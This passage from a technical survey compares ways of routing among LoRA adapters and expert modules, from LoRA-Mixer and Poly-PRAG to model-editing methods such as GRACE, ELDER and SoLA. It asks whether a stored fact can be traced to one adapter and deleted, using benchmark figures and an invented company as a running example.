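Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Mixer*, combine the two approaches. Their adapters can come from public collections, or from a single training run in which each example has a domain label and goes entirely to the adapter for that domain. Several adapters then train in the same run, but each still has its own data. In a second stage, the router learns soft weights with this loss:

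total loss = prediction loss + routing loss + β Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖²

Here θᵢ stands for adapter i's current parameters and θᵢ⁰ for their values after the first stage. The last term penalizes changes to the adapters but does not freeze them. If medical examples in the second stage alter the mathematics adapter, the first-stage record no longer covers all of that adapter's training data. An engineer who relies on the record should freeze the adapters, as Li and colleagues did when they tested downloaded ones. The first stage used 40,000 examples and took 8.9 hours on one processor, while the second used 2,000 and took 1.7 hours.

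Li and colleagues' routing loss is a balancing term minus λ times the average entropy of the weights. Entropy is high when the router spreads its weight evenly across adapters and low when it strongly favours one. They want the router to balance its use of adapters across the whole dataset but strongly favour one for each token. Minimising the formula as printed would instead reward spreading the weight evenly for each token. In their tests, entropy fell from 1.9 to 1.2 as they raised the strength of both terms, so the printed sign may be a mistake, and anyone who reimplements the method should check it.

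### What learned routing gains

Li and colleagues compared their routed system with single adapters, each trained for the task being tested. On Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, routing raised scores on all seven main benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Scores rose from 65.1 to 65.5 per cent in school mathematics and from 55.6 to 57.3 per cent in programming. Scores on three further tests of reading and common sense rose by 4.2 to 5.0 points.

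Some of that gain could come from the extra adapter training in the second stage. The test with five downloaded adapters avoids this problem because those adapters stayed frozen. Routing improved four of the five language tasks by 0.6 to 1.8 points and lowered the fifth by 0.8. These changes are relative to each task's own adapter, so using other adapters as well must sometimes have helped.

Molavi and colleagues found no such gain over the right single adapter. Their averages across the five datasets, in per cent, were:

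| Method | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.5 | 73.9 |
| Each dataset with its own adapter | 72.7 | 79.7 |
| LoRA-Mixer with two adapters per token | 70.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard routing per token | 72.1 | 79.8 |
| Classifier that picks one adapter per prompt | 72.8 | 79.9 |

The hard router did about as well as always using the right adapter, and better than the soft mixture. But a simple classifier that read the whole prompt did slightly better, because it identified the dataset correctly 99.7 per cent of the time. Choosing an adapter separately for each token helped only when a prompt mixed subjects. When Molavi and colleagues put one mathematics problem and one reading question in each prompt, the token-level router averaged 66.0 per cent and the classifier 62.8 per cent, and all of the router's advantage came from the reading questions.

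Most of these adapters hold skills more than facts. The school mathematics questions test a method, and the reading questions supply the passage that contains the answer. Medical questions come closer to recall, but the adapter may mainly teach the model to use what it already knows. Part of the smaller model's large improvement may come from learning to answer in the required format, which earned a small bonus in training. A skill can survive some mixing of adapters, but a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a learned router would recall facts stored in separate adapters.

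### Where tracing goes wrong

Six problems can prevent an engineer from tracing where a fact is stored when a learned router is used. All six can occur when joint training is combined with soft routing. Separately trained, frozen adapters avoid some of them, and hard routing changes others.

| Problem | Frozen adapters, soft routing | Frozen adapters, hard routing |
|---|---|---|
| No record of which text each adapter learned | Avoided | Avoided |
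| Weight differs from contribution | Remains | Reduced: unselected adapters contribute nothing |
| Content common to all adapters always acts | Remains | Remains |
| Selection varies by token and layer | Remains | Remains, unless one adapter serves the whole prompt |
| Balancing sends similar text to different adapters | Affects answers, but cannot copy facts | Affects answers, but cannot copy facts |
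| The router keeps information about its training data | Remains | Remains |

### No separate training record

Suppose an engineer trains eight adapters jointly on all of Pellworth's files. The announcement of the move to Leeds is in the training pool, but no adapter has its own list of training documents. The router may use one adapter mostly for street names and another for cities, or spread the announcement thinly over all eight.

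The engineer could log the router's weights during training. For a 30-token announcement seen three times, with eight adapters and 64 places where the router acts, the log would contain 46,080 weights. Adding up each adapter's weights would show how strongly it was exposed to the announcement, but not what it learned. Hard routing makes the log simpler because each token trains only one adapter at each place, though different tokens of the announcement can still train different adapters.

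Separately trained adapters do not have this problem, and a router added later cannot create it as long as the adapters stay frozen. If a router weights the notices adapter at 0.6 and the contracts adapter at 0.4 and the model answers "Mill Lane", the engineer may be unable to tell which adapter supplied the address. But the engineer still knows that only the notices adapter was trained on the notices, and can remove it if their owner asks. The same holds for the adapters that Li and colleagues train with domain labels, provided the second stage leaves them unchanged.

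### A weight is not a contribution

A router's weight is only half of what determines an adapter's effect. The other half is the size of the adapter's output, BᵢAᵢx. Suppose the contracts adapter has a weight of 0.9 and an output of length 0.2, while the notices adapter has a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 8:

contracts: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

notices: 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

The notices adapter changes the layer's output more than four times as much as the contracts adapter, although someone reading only a log of weights would credit the contracts adapter. Molavi and colleagues found that when a soft router mixed two adapters on mathematics problems, the larger weight averaged about 0.71. The adapter with the remaining 0.29 would still have the greater effect if its output vector were more than about two and a half times as long. Even a longer output vector does not prove that the adapter supplied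 the fact.

Weights are even less informative when adapters produce similar outputs. If two adapters respond identically to an input, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 have exactly the same effect as 0.1 and 0.9. Qiao and Mahdavi (2026), in *Collaboration through Diversity and Specialization via Orthogonality for Improved LoRA-based MoE*, work out when this cannot happen. For N adapters, they take the cosine of the angle between each pair of outputs, square it, and average over all pairs to get ω. They then define δ = √(N(N − 1)ω). If δ is below one and every output has at least length m, then, leaving out a constant scaling factor:

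‖change in combined output‖² ≥ m² (1 − δ) ‖change in weights‖²

If the cosines between adapters are small enough, any change in the weights must change the layer's output. This condition is easy to meet with two adapters, where the cosine must be below about 0.71. With eight, the average squared cosine must be below 1/56, or a typical cosine of about 0.13. Weights can still be distinguishable when the condition fails. Qiao and Mahdavi note that even when it holds, different weights can lead to the same predictions, so the result cannot identify the source of a fact.

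Experiments on ordinary MoE models support the warning about weights. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed either the highest-weighted or the lowest-weighted active expert at 200 token positions in each tested layer of three such models. If weight measured importance, removing the highest-weighted expert should have damaged the prediction more, but it reliably did so only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, and the effect there was small. In the early and middle OLMoE layers they tested, removing seven of the eight active experts barely changed the prediction on average. These experts were trained with the rest of the model, and the test text was ordinary Wikipedia prose, so adapters that hold rare facts might behave differently. Still, an engineer has no good reason to assume that the highest-weighted adapter matters most.

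Freezing the adapters does not help and may even make the mismatch worse, because separately trained adapters can have outputs of very different sizes. Under hard routing, the unselected adapters contribute nothing at that place, which narrows the search. But the selected adapter may also contribute very little, with the base model supplying the answer.

### What the adapters have in common

Adapters in one library often share some content. Every Pellworth department might use letterhead with the Leeds address, for example, and every adapter might have learned the same question-and-answer format. Write each adapter's update as a common part C plus its own part Dᵢ. If the weights sum to one, the combined update is:

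Σᵢ gᵢ(C + Dᵢ)x = Cx + Σᵢ gᵢDᵢx

The common part, Cx, acts at full strength whatever weights the router assigns, as long as they add up to one. Hard routing gives the same result because every adapter contains C. The common part weakens only if the weights add up to less than one. For example, a router that keeps the top two of the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without rescaling them applies C at 0.91 of its full strength.

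If C contains the address, every adapter is sufficient for it and none is necessary. Testing an adapter from an unrelated department would show this.

Some systems include parameters that all the experts share. The hard-routed system of Molavi and colleagues has an extra adapter in the attention layers that is active whichever expert the router selects, and it is trained on the worked answers from all five datasets. Without it, average accuracy fell from 72.1 to 67.5 per cent on the smaller model and from 79.8 to 78.7 per cent on the larger one. In a library of adapters that store facts, a shared adapter like this could learn some of the facts in the router's training examples, and the records for the separate adapters would not show it. In Qiao and Mahdavi's design, all the adapters share one matrix A and differ only in B. Deleting one adapter's B therefore leaves the shared A, which was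 trained on the data for all the adapters, including the deleted one.

### Selection by token and layer

A router that chooses separately for each token in each layer might favour the notices adapter for "Mill" and the contracts adapter for "Leeds", then do the reverse a few layers later. In that case, the question of which adapter the system used has no single answer.

When adapters are trained separately, an adapter's name refers to the same training data in every layer. The notices adapter, for example, has a pair of matrices at each place it modifies the model, and all the pairs were trained on the notices. In a jointly trained system, the third adapter in layer 10 and the third adapter in layer 11 share only their number, unless the design links them. A fact must then be traced to individual adapters in individual layers, and there may be hundreds of these.

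Removing an adapter can also change the routing in later layers, because each layer's router takes as input a vector x that depends on the earlier layers. For example, removing the notices adapter in layer 5 can change which adapters act in layer 6 and beyond. If the model still gives the same answer, the adapter may have been unimportant, or the later routers may have selected other adapters that made up for its removal. The engineer can separate these cases by repeating the test with the later routing weights fixed at the values recorded before the removal.

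Studies of factual recall in MoE models have met both difficulties. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) kept the routing fixed and found one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model that repeatedly helped produce correct facts. That expert accounted for only part of the effect, and in other cases the effect came from a group of experts together. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that the experts important for a given question were spread fairly evenly over the layers. With those experts removed, the model sometimes still reached the right answer by another route. The experts this paper identified help retrieve a fact but do not necessarily store it.

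A classifier that picks one adapter for the whole prompt solves this problem, since only that adapter can then have supplied the answer. Hard routing that selects again for every token does not solve it. However, Molavi and colleagues measured lower accuracy on mixed prompts when one adapter was used for the whole prompt.

### Balancing and duplicated facts

A load-balancing loss rewards equal use of the adapters, whether or not that division suits the text. If a training step contains only notices from Pellworth and there are four adapters, the loss is lowest when each adapter gets a quarter of the tokens. Over repeated passes, the router may send the same notice to different adapters, and each may learn the address in it.

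Omi and colleagues argue that this wastes capacity in MoE models. When a router's weights are nearly equal, a tiny change in a token's vector can send it to a different expert, so several experts learn from similar tokens. They tested an alternative loss that pushes the rows of the router matrix to be perpendicular to one another and of length one, so that similar tokens get similar scores. In a model with 3.1 billion parameters, the lowest average cosine similarity between experts' outputs in any layer was 0.024 with the standard loss and 0.003 with theirs. Their model also reached the same prediction loss with about 36 per cent less training text. Both similarities are small, and similar outputs need not mean duplicate facts. The experiment supports the general mechanism but does not show how often an adapter would acquire a second copy of an address.

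The effect also depends on how much text the balancing loss covers at once. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing but Not Thinking* that early MoE models computed it over small batches. The text in a batch often came from one domain, so the loss forced the router to spread each domain across all the experts. Many newer models compute the loss over a much larger batch or balance the load by other means. If a large batch contains notices from four companies, each adapter can handle one company's notices and the load is still equal. LoRA training, however, often uses very small batches. Li and colleagues, for instance, process one example at a time and combine the gradients from four. A balancing loss computed separately for each example would spread a single document over every adapter.

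Removing the balancing loss does not fully solve the problem. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which the router never develops strong preferences and the experts learn similar features. You cannot tell from balanced totals whether experts specialise by task. In LoRA-Mixer, each expert handled between 15 and 18 per cent of a mixed sample, but the shares differed clearly from task to task. When Li and colleagues used only the standard balancing loss, the shares were nearly equal on each task as well.

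Balancing cannot copy a fact into a frozen adapter. It can make the router send a question about Pellworth's address to an adapter that never learned the address, which lowers accuracy but doesn't change where the address is stored. With joint training, hard routing does not prevent duplication, because the same sentence can train one adapter at full strength on one pass and a different adapter on the next.

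### Information in the router itself

A trained router also retains information from its training data. With a linear router and ordinary gradient descent, each row of W_r equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the token vectors x from training. Because softmax normalizes across all the adapters, a token from the notices also affects the row for the contracts adapter. If the engineer later deletes the notices adapter and its row, traces of the notices remain in the other rows. This applies to frozen adapters and to hard routing whenever the router's training examples include the protected text. The traces may be small, but the deletion is incomplete until the engineer retrains the router without that text.

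Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routing Reveals Membership*, found that records of expert selection can help reveal whether a text was in a model's fine-tuning data, even when the router stayed frozen during fine-tuning. The vectors that the router receives contained this information, and its choices exposed part of it. The logs an engineer keeps for tracing facts may therefore need the same protection as the training data.

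### Documents in shared adapters

Poly-PRAG is the most direct example of these problems for stored documents. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* proposes it as a less resource-intensive alternative to one adapter per document. The method encodes 300 documents in 20 shared adapters of rank 4. Each document has a row of 20 routing values in every layer, and training adjusts the rows and the adapters together. When a question arrives, a keyword search finds three documents, and the system looks up their rows to decide how to combine the adapters.

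The routing depends on the document and not on the individual token, so the weights stay the same throughout an answer. They do differ between layers, and between the matrices within a layer. Poly-PRAG combines the A and B matrices separately:

combined update = (Σᵢ αᵢBᵢ)(Σⱼ αⱼAⱼ)

For a document that uses two adapters at weights of 0.5, this gives:

0.25 (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Averaging finished adapters creates cross terms such as B₁A₂ as a side effect. Here those terms are present throughout training, so the model can learn to use them. Its recall of a street name, for example, could depend on B₁A₂, in which case it would need both adapters to produce the name. Removing the first adapter deletes three of the four products, two of which also involve the second adapter.

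The system answers questions well. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over eight groups of questions from four datasets. The last column shows the scores when every document uses all the adapters equally.

| Base model | No documents | Documents in the prompt | One adapter per document | Poly-PRAG | Poly-PRAG, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
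| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 22.8 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 32.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 23.8 | 23.3 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 25.1 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 33.0 | 31.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 35.5 |

On the smallest model, more than half of the advantage of shared adapters over separate ones comes from one group of questions, on which the score rose from 24.3 to 49.2. On the largest model, the average advantage is about one point. Storage falls much more, from 12 gigabytes to 42 megabytes for the smallest model with eight shared adapters.

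The equal-weights test shows that the routing values matter. On PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, the largest model scored 8.0 without documents, 14.3 with equal weights and 28.2 with learned weights. A document's facts therefore depend on its row of routing values as well as on the shared adapters, so an engineer who examines only the adapters sees only part of how the facts are stored.

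A plot of Poly-PRAG's adapter weights for a single document shows that they are uneven and change from layer to layer. A second plot groups documents by their routing values in the first layer. Three documents in one group belong to questions about which occupation two people share, such as the film directors Charles Burnett and Alan J. Pakula. The paper takes this as a sign that particular adapters can answer questions of that kind.

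The plots do not show where Burnett's occupation is stored. The documents may be grouped together because their questions have the same form, because they all describe people's jobs, or both. If the shared adapters mainly hold a way of comparing occupations, the occupations themselves must come from somewhere else, such as other layers, small differences between the rows, or the base model. The paper's evidence consists of weights, and it does not report removing one adapter at a time to measure what each contributes.

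An engineer can still trace an answer to the documents the search returned, because the system looks up their rows by name. Deletion is harder, since erasing a document's row stops the system from selecting that document but leaves all the adapters trained on it in place.

Poly-PRAG can also add a document by training only a new router row while the adapters stay frozen. In a test on Qwen2.5 that held back 3 per cent of the documents, this scored 41.4, against 42.5 for the full method and 39.5 for the base model without any documents. If the gain of about two points over the base model came from new facts, some information about a document would be stored in the router and in no adapter. The gain could also come from a general improvement in answering, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

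## A thousand edited facts under a learned router and under a lookup table

Model editing changes single facts in a trained model, such as the city where a company has its head office, without retraining the rest. Corrections usually arrive one after another, so each new edit must leave the earlier ones intact. Researchers have tried both lookup tables and learned routers for this. Each edit is one question with one answer, so the trade-offs of each design are easier to see than in a library of whole documents.

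Papers on model editing usually report three scores. Reliability is the share of edited questions that the model still answers correctly after all the edits. Generalization is the same share for rephrasings that were not used in editing. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Many of these papers use ZsRE, a set of factual questions with rephrasings made by translating each question into another language and back.

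### Looking up an edit by its key

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, an early lookup design that attaches a table to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model read the edited question, and the value is a vector trained to make the model give the new answer. For a new question, the system finds the key nearest to the question's vector. If the vector lies within that key's radius, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. GRACE has no LoRA adapters, but later designs use its lookup rule to select them.

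The radii change as edits arrive. Suppose each entry starts with a radius of 0.5, and an engineer corrects Pellworth's address and then the address of Orrin Castings, whose question gives a vector 0.8 away from Pellworth's. The two regions would overlap and the answers differ, so GRACE sets both radii to 0.4. If the answers were the same, GRACE would widen the first entry's radius to cover both questions.

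Storing several edits under one key saves space, but deleting that key undoes all of them. In a test on T5, a model with 60 million parameters, 1,000 edits needed 137 keys, an average of 7.3 edits per key. The edits were 200 questions in five phrasings each, so some keys must have covered several questions with the same answer. A larger starting radius catches more rephrasings but also more unrelated questions. With a starting radius of 0.1, the table grew to 547 keys, and about 60 per cent of the unseen rephrasings fell within the radius of at least one key.

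*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) kept the keys and radii but made each key point to a small LoRA adapter shared by a whole batch of edits. In the paper's example, 100 edits share a rank-2 adapter, so 1,000 edits need ten adapters. Each key is specific to a single edit, but deleting an adapter removes all 100 edits that share it.

Deleting a key may not undo its edit either. MELO groups nearby keys with the same answer into a cluster, finds the cluster nearest to the question, and uses the nearest key in it. After a deletion, the question can still fall inside the cluster, where a neighbouring key may point to the same adapter. If clusters with different answers overlap, MELO shrinks the older one and drops any edits left outside it.

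### ELDER's shared adapters

*ELDER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with a learned router. It attaches four rank-8 adapters to the feedforward part of each of six layers, and the total stays at 24 as edits arrive. The router in each layer takes as input the hidden state of the question's last token, the vector the model has computed for that token so far. It gives the four adapters softmax weights and keeps the top two. Every token then uses the same two adapters at the same weights.

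These weights change gradually with the hidden state, so a small change in wording usually changes the mixture only slightly. In GRACE, the same rewording can move a question outside the radius and switch the edit off completely.

To keep facts from interfering with one another, ELDER gives each its own combination of adapters. For each edit, it draws a random pair of adapters in every layer, and the six pairs together form the edit's allocation code. Edits with the same answer share a code, so two companies based in Leeds could have the same one. A guided loss trains the router to select the assigned pairs:

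total loss = prediction loss − λ Σ log s

The sum runs over the 12 assigned adapters, s is the router's weight for each, and λ is 0.01. The weights in a layer sum to one, so the added term is smallest when both assigned adapters have a weight of 0.5. The guided loss therefore pushes the router to split each fact evenly between two adapters in every layer.

ELDER also has a check that sends unrelated inputs to the base model alone. It stores a 24-bit code for each edit, with a one for every selected adapter. Before a new input reaches the first of the six layers, ELDER computes the input's code and counts the positions where it differs from each stored code. It applies the adapters only if the closest stored code differs in fewer than 12 positions.

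### What an allocation code identifies

Each edit uses two of the four adapters in each of the six layers. Four adapters can form six pairs, so there are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible codes, far more than 1,000 edits need. But there are only 24 adapters, so many edits share each one. If use is even, each adapter is used in 1,000 × 2/4 = 500 edits.

Pellworth's address would depend on 12 adapters. Removing one of them would affect about 500 edits. Removing all 12 would almost certainly disturb all 999 other edits, because an edit would be spared only if it used exactly the other two adapters in every layer, and a random code has a 1 in 46,656 chance of doing so. The engineer can therefore use a code to see which stored edit a question resembles, but can't remove any adapter without affecting other facts.

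Deleting the stored code would not reliably undo the edit. Two random codes differ in 12 positions on average, and in fewer than 12 about 36 per cent of the time. With hundreds of other codes in the store, any input will almost certainly be close enough to one of them to keep the adapters active.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on the check, because unrelated questions should pass it just as easily. Yet Li, Wang and colleagues report that LLaMA2-7B kept its general abilities, averaging 32.1 on eight other tasks before the ZsRE edits and 32.3 after. In their plot, the codes of 20 unrelated questions also lie apart from those of the edits. Perhaps the trained router uses far fewer combinations than random assignment would, or the software differs from the published description. Anyone who builds on ELDER should measure how often the check switches the adapters off.

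### Rephrased questions

Li, Wang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence to LLaMA2-7B, then tested the model on the edited questions and on rephrasings of them. The scores are percentages.

| Method | ZsRE, edited | ZsRE, rephrased | CounterFact, edited | CounterFact, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 89.48 | 0.46 | 77.70 | 63.35 |
| MELO | 64.57 | 42.93 | 51.39 | 35.71 |
| ELDER | 93.96 | 90.21 | 95.07 | 90.79 |

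GRACE retained most of the ZsRE edits but almost never applied them to rephrased prompts. It handled rephrasings much better on CounterFact, so a lookup table does not always fail on new wording. The result depends on how close the model's representations of the two phrasings are, relative to the radius within which GRACE applies an edit.

ELDER keeps most of its robustness without the codes, and still scored 87.19 on rephrased ZsRE questions when the guided loss was removed. Replacing the guided loss with a load-balancing loss lowered the score to 71.39. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to their small batches, which held only four edits each. The result is direct evidence that balancing can harm the recall of facts, though it does not show whether any fact ended up in several adapters.

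A router trained on a sequence of edits may also stop using the expert that learned a fact, so a log of which expert learned it may not identify the one used later. In *LEMoE*, Wang and Li (2024) gave LLaMA2-7B a conventional MoE module with four experts and trained it on 100 batches of ten ZsRE edits. The model answered nearly all of each batch's questions correctly right after training on that batch, but by the end its overall score was only about 60 per cent, and its scores on some early batches were close to zero. At test time, the router often sent a question to a different expert from the one that had trained on it. This happened much less when the model was trained on all 1,000 edits together.

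Wang and Li address this by adding a new expert for each batch and freezing the earlier experts and their keys. With five batches of 200 edits, this system answered 82 per cent of edited questions and 59 per cent of rephrasings. When they put a conventional router back into the same system, it answered 70 and 43 per cent. An engineer can trace an edit to its expert, but each expert holds 200 edits.

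### Revoking an edit by deleting its key

*Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents SoLA, which returns to the lookup table and never changes an adapter or its keys once the adapter is trained. At inference, the first edited layer compares the last token's hidden state with the stored keys. If the nearest key is less than 0.01 away, SoLA applies that key's adapter in all the edited layers. Luo and colleagues froze the keys because MELO's cluster centres move as edits arrive. In their test on court documents, MELO selected the wrong adapter more often when its centres had moved more times.

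To revoke an edit, the engineer deletes its key. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with five ZsRE questions. The base model placed the star Nu Cancri in the constellation Hydra, and the edited model answered Cancer. After they deleted the key, the model answered Hydra again. Deleting the keys for three other questions also brought back the original wrong answers. They kept the key for the fifth question, and the model still gave the edited answer.

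Five examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and the result follows from the design because, if no other key is close enough, no adapter acts and the model is the base model. The demonstration doesn't include the harder cases, which are rephrasings and questions that lie near another key. Luo and colleagues describe this kind of rollback as the first in the literature, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that GRACE's edits "can easily be undone" because the table is separate from the model.

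Undoing an edit is much harder once it is mixed into shared weights. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with models whose edits were written directly into the base weights. The method splits an edited matrix into components and trains a gate on each entry of the strongest ones, to move the model's answers on chosen facts back towards the originals. In one test on GPT2-XL, the repaired model's answers matched the edited model's on 74 per cent of the edits it was supposed to keep. Jiang and colleagues conclude that this method can separate a moderate number of edits. In SoLA, by contrast, deleting a key needs no training and leaves the other keys and adapters unchanged.

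Deleting a key leaves the trained adapter in storage, however, and the fact may still be in it. Whether the engineer can delete the adapter too depends on how many edits share it. Luo and colleagues describe each edit as having its own adapter, but their method assigns an adapter to an "editing task" of n examples and stores one key per example. The engineer can safely delete the adapter if n is 1, but if n is 100, deleting it loses 99 other edits. Luo and colleagues report 0.08 million extra parameters for BERT, a small language model, but this figure doesn't show how many edits share an adapter. One adapter with their settings has about 46,000 parameters, so either the figure counts only the parameters trained at one time or a great many edits share an adapter.

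The threshold of 0.01 is also hard to interpret because the paper does not name its distance function. With Euclidean distance, which GRACE and MELO use, the threshold would be very strict compared with their starting radii on small T5 models, which were 0.5 for GRACE and 75 for MELO. SoLA would then match little beyond the exact wording of an edit, and rephrasings would get the base model's old answer. With cosine distance, two vectors could be about eight degrees apart and still match, which might admit some rephrasings.

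SoLA's results don't settle this, because they include no score on unseen rephrasings. Luo and colleagues instead plot five questions with their rephrasings, and each group forms a cluster. The plotting method, t-SNE, does not preserve distances, so the plot cannot show whether a rephrasing lies within 0.01 of its key.

### Why the published rankings disagree

MELO scores higher than ELDER in SoLA's comparison, the reverse of ELDER's own tests. On ZsRE, Luo and colleagues use T5-Small and score answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. MELO gets 0.98 on the edited questions and ELDER gets 0.97, nearly a tie. Their other two tests use BERT to classify court documents and GPT2-XL to correct generated biographies. ELDER's largest advantage was on unseen rephrasings with LLaMA2-7B, which SoLA's comparison doesn't test.

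MELO's settings probably matter as well. Its scores in the SoLA paper are identical to those published by Yu, Chen and colleagues, who chose radii for the models they tested. Li, Wang and colleagues had to adapt MELO to LLaMA2-7B, where a radius that suits T5 may be useless.

The column headings in SoLA's main results appear to be swapped. As printed, MELO scores 0.72 on edited ZsRE questions and 0.98 on unrelated ones, while the MELO paper reports the reverse. The GRACE scores have the same problem. If the headings were correct, MELO would have lost more than a quarter of its edits.

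*LadderEdit* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares all three older methods on the same model, LLaMA-3-8B, after 1,000 ZsRE edits. The table lists the scores it reports on rephrased questions beside the earlier ones, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | GRACE | MELO | ELDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Chen and colleagues, T5-Small | 94 | 97 | Not tested |
| Li, Wang and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | 0.46 | 42.93 | 90.21 |
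| Yu, Qiu and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 37 | 59 | 55 |

The T5 scores are high partly because half of each question's phrasings were among the edits, so the table usually contained a phrasing similar to the unseen one. ELDER's large lead disappeared on LLaMA-3-8B. Its score there fell from 72 after 100 edits to 44 after 2,000, as one would expect when more facts share 24 adapters. But MELO's score also fell, from 76 to 49, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that ELDER kept high reliability on edited questions up to 4,000 edits. Each team was comparing its own method with rivals, and neither result settles how robust ELDER is.

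### One adapter for each fact

Yu, Qiu and colleagues also trained a separate adapter for every edit. Under oracle routing, which always selects the correct adapter, these adapters answered 91 per cent of rephrased questions correctly after 1,000 edits. They had therefore learned the facts well enough to handle new wording, and the remaining difficulty was selecting the right adapter.

Ordinary text search did this fairly well, scoring 86 per cent with a search model trained on the edit prompts. A general embedding model without that training scored 81 per cent in a test that used compressed versions of the adapters. Both scores are well above those of MELO and ELDER in the same study, and answers to unrelated questions changed at most about 2 per cent of the time. Training the search model did not change the adapters, so it could not mix their facts.

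The main drawback of separate adapters is storage. At 10,000 edits, they took 100.93 gigabytes, about 10 megabytes per fact, while ELDER took 0.08 gigabytes. LadderEdit reduces storage by keeping only the strongest components of each adapter. It tests whether the compressed adapter still answers the edited question and some rephrasings without changing unrelated answers, and raises the rank if the adapter fails. On ZsRE, 81 per cent of edits passed at rank 1. The total fell to 19.44 gigabytes, and accuracy on rephrasings after 1,000 edits stayed at 91 per cent.

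These results weaken the case for giving up separate adapters to gain robustness to rewording. ELDER was more robust than GRACE and MELO in its own tests, but no one can undo a single edit by removing one of its adapters. Separate adapters with a good text search can offer both robustness and removable edits, at least for a thousand short facts that each have one clear question. ELDER's design makes more sense when storage is very limited and nobody expects to withdraw individual edits.

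## Choosing adapters without training a router

A general text-search model, with no training on the edits, found the right adapter often enough to answer 81 per cent of LadderEdit's rephrased questions. It is one of many training-free routers, which select adapters using the adapters' weights, stored examples, source documents or written descriptions. An engineer can add any of these routers to a library of separately trained adapters without changing the adapters, so each adapter can still be traced to its training data. But the routers differ greatly in how many adapters they apply to one answer, which determines how far the engineer can narrow down the source of a fact.

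### Scoring adapters by their weights

Arrow and SpectR both use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For an adapter of rank r:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

The vectors v₁ to vᵣ are input directions, and u₁ to uᵣ are output directions. Each has length one, and the vectors in each set are perpendicular to one another. The singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, set how strongly the adapter converts each input direction into the matching output direction. For a token's vector x, the adapter's output is

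BAx = Σⱼ σⱼ (vⱼᵀx) uⱼ

Here vⱼᵀx is the amount of x that lies along vⱼ. Because the output directions are perpendicular, the squared length of the output is

‖BAx‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼᵀx)²

Among inputs of length one, the output is longest when x points along v₁. Ostapenko and colleagues therefore use v₁ as the adapter's prototype in Arrow and score the adapter by |v₁ᵀx|. They take the absolute value because the decomposition works equally well with −v₁. Arrow keeps the few adapters with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights with softmax.

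A single direction describes a rank-1 adapter completely but may miss most of what a higher-rank one does. In *SpectR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) use all r directions vⱼ and score the adapter by √Σⱼ(vⱼᵀx)², the length of x's projection onto their span. This score omits the singular values, but their later papers include them, which makes the score equal to ‖BAx‖, the length of the adapter's output.

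The three scores can favour different adapters. In this invented example, each adapter has rank 2 and x has length one:

| Adapter | Singular values | Amount of x along each direction | Arrow | SpectR, original | SpectR, with singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 3 and 2 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.84 |
| Contracts | 4 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 2.00 |

Arrow selects the contracts adapter because x lies closer to that adapter's main direction. The original SpectR selects the notices adapter because its two directions together cover more of x. Including the singular values switches the choice back to the contracts adapter, because its main direction is stronger.

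Both SpectR scores also have a bias that matters when a library mixes adapters of different ranks or update strengths. On unrelated text, the original score grows with the square root of the rank, so a rank-32 adapter scores about twice as high as a rank-8 one. The later score grows with the strength of the update, so doubling every entry of B doubles the adapter's score on every input, whatever facts the adapter holds.

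Fleshman and Van Durme compared Arrow with the original SpectR on four base models and nine language tasks, with one adapter per task. Each router kept four of the nine adapters for each token, so random selection would include the right one 44 per cent of the time. Averaged over the tasks, Arrow included it 48 to 50 per cent of the time and SpectR 52 to 55 per cent. Perfect accuracy was unlikely because many tokens look the same in every task.

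SpectR could do well on a task while mostly using other tasks' adapters. On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, Llama-3B with SpectR reached 87 per cent of the score it got with the task's own adapter, against 63 per cent without adapters. Yet that adapter was among the four selected for only 30 per cent of tokens. Fleshman and Van Durme attribute this to similarities between some tasks. A skill can transfer between similar tasks, but facts usually cannot. When Pulici and colleagues replaced an article's adapter with that of the most similar article, the model recalled no more of the missing facts than the base model did.

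### Scoring a thousand adapters

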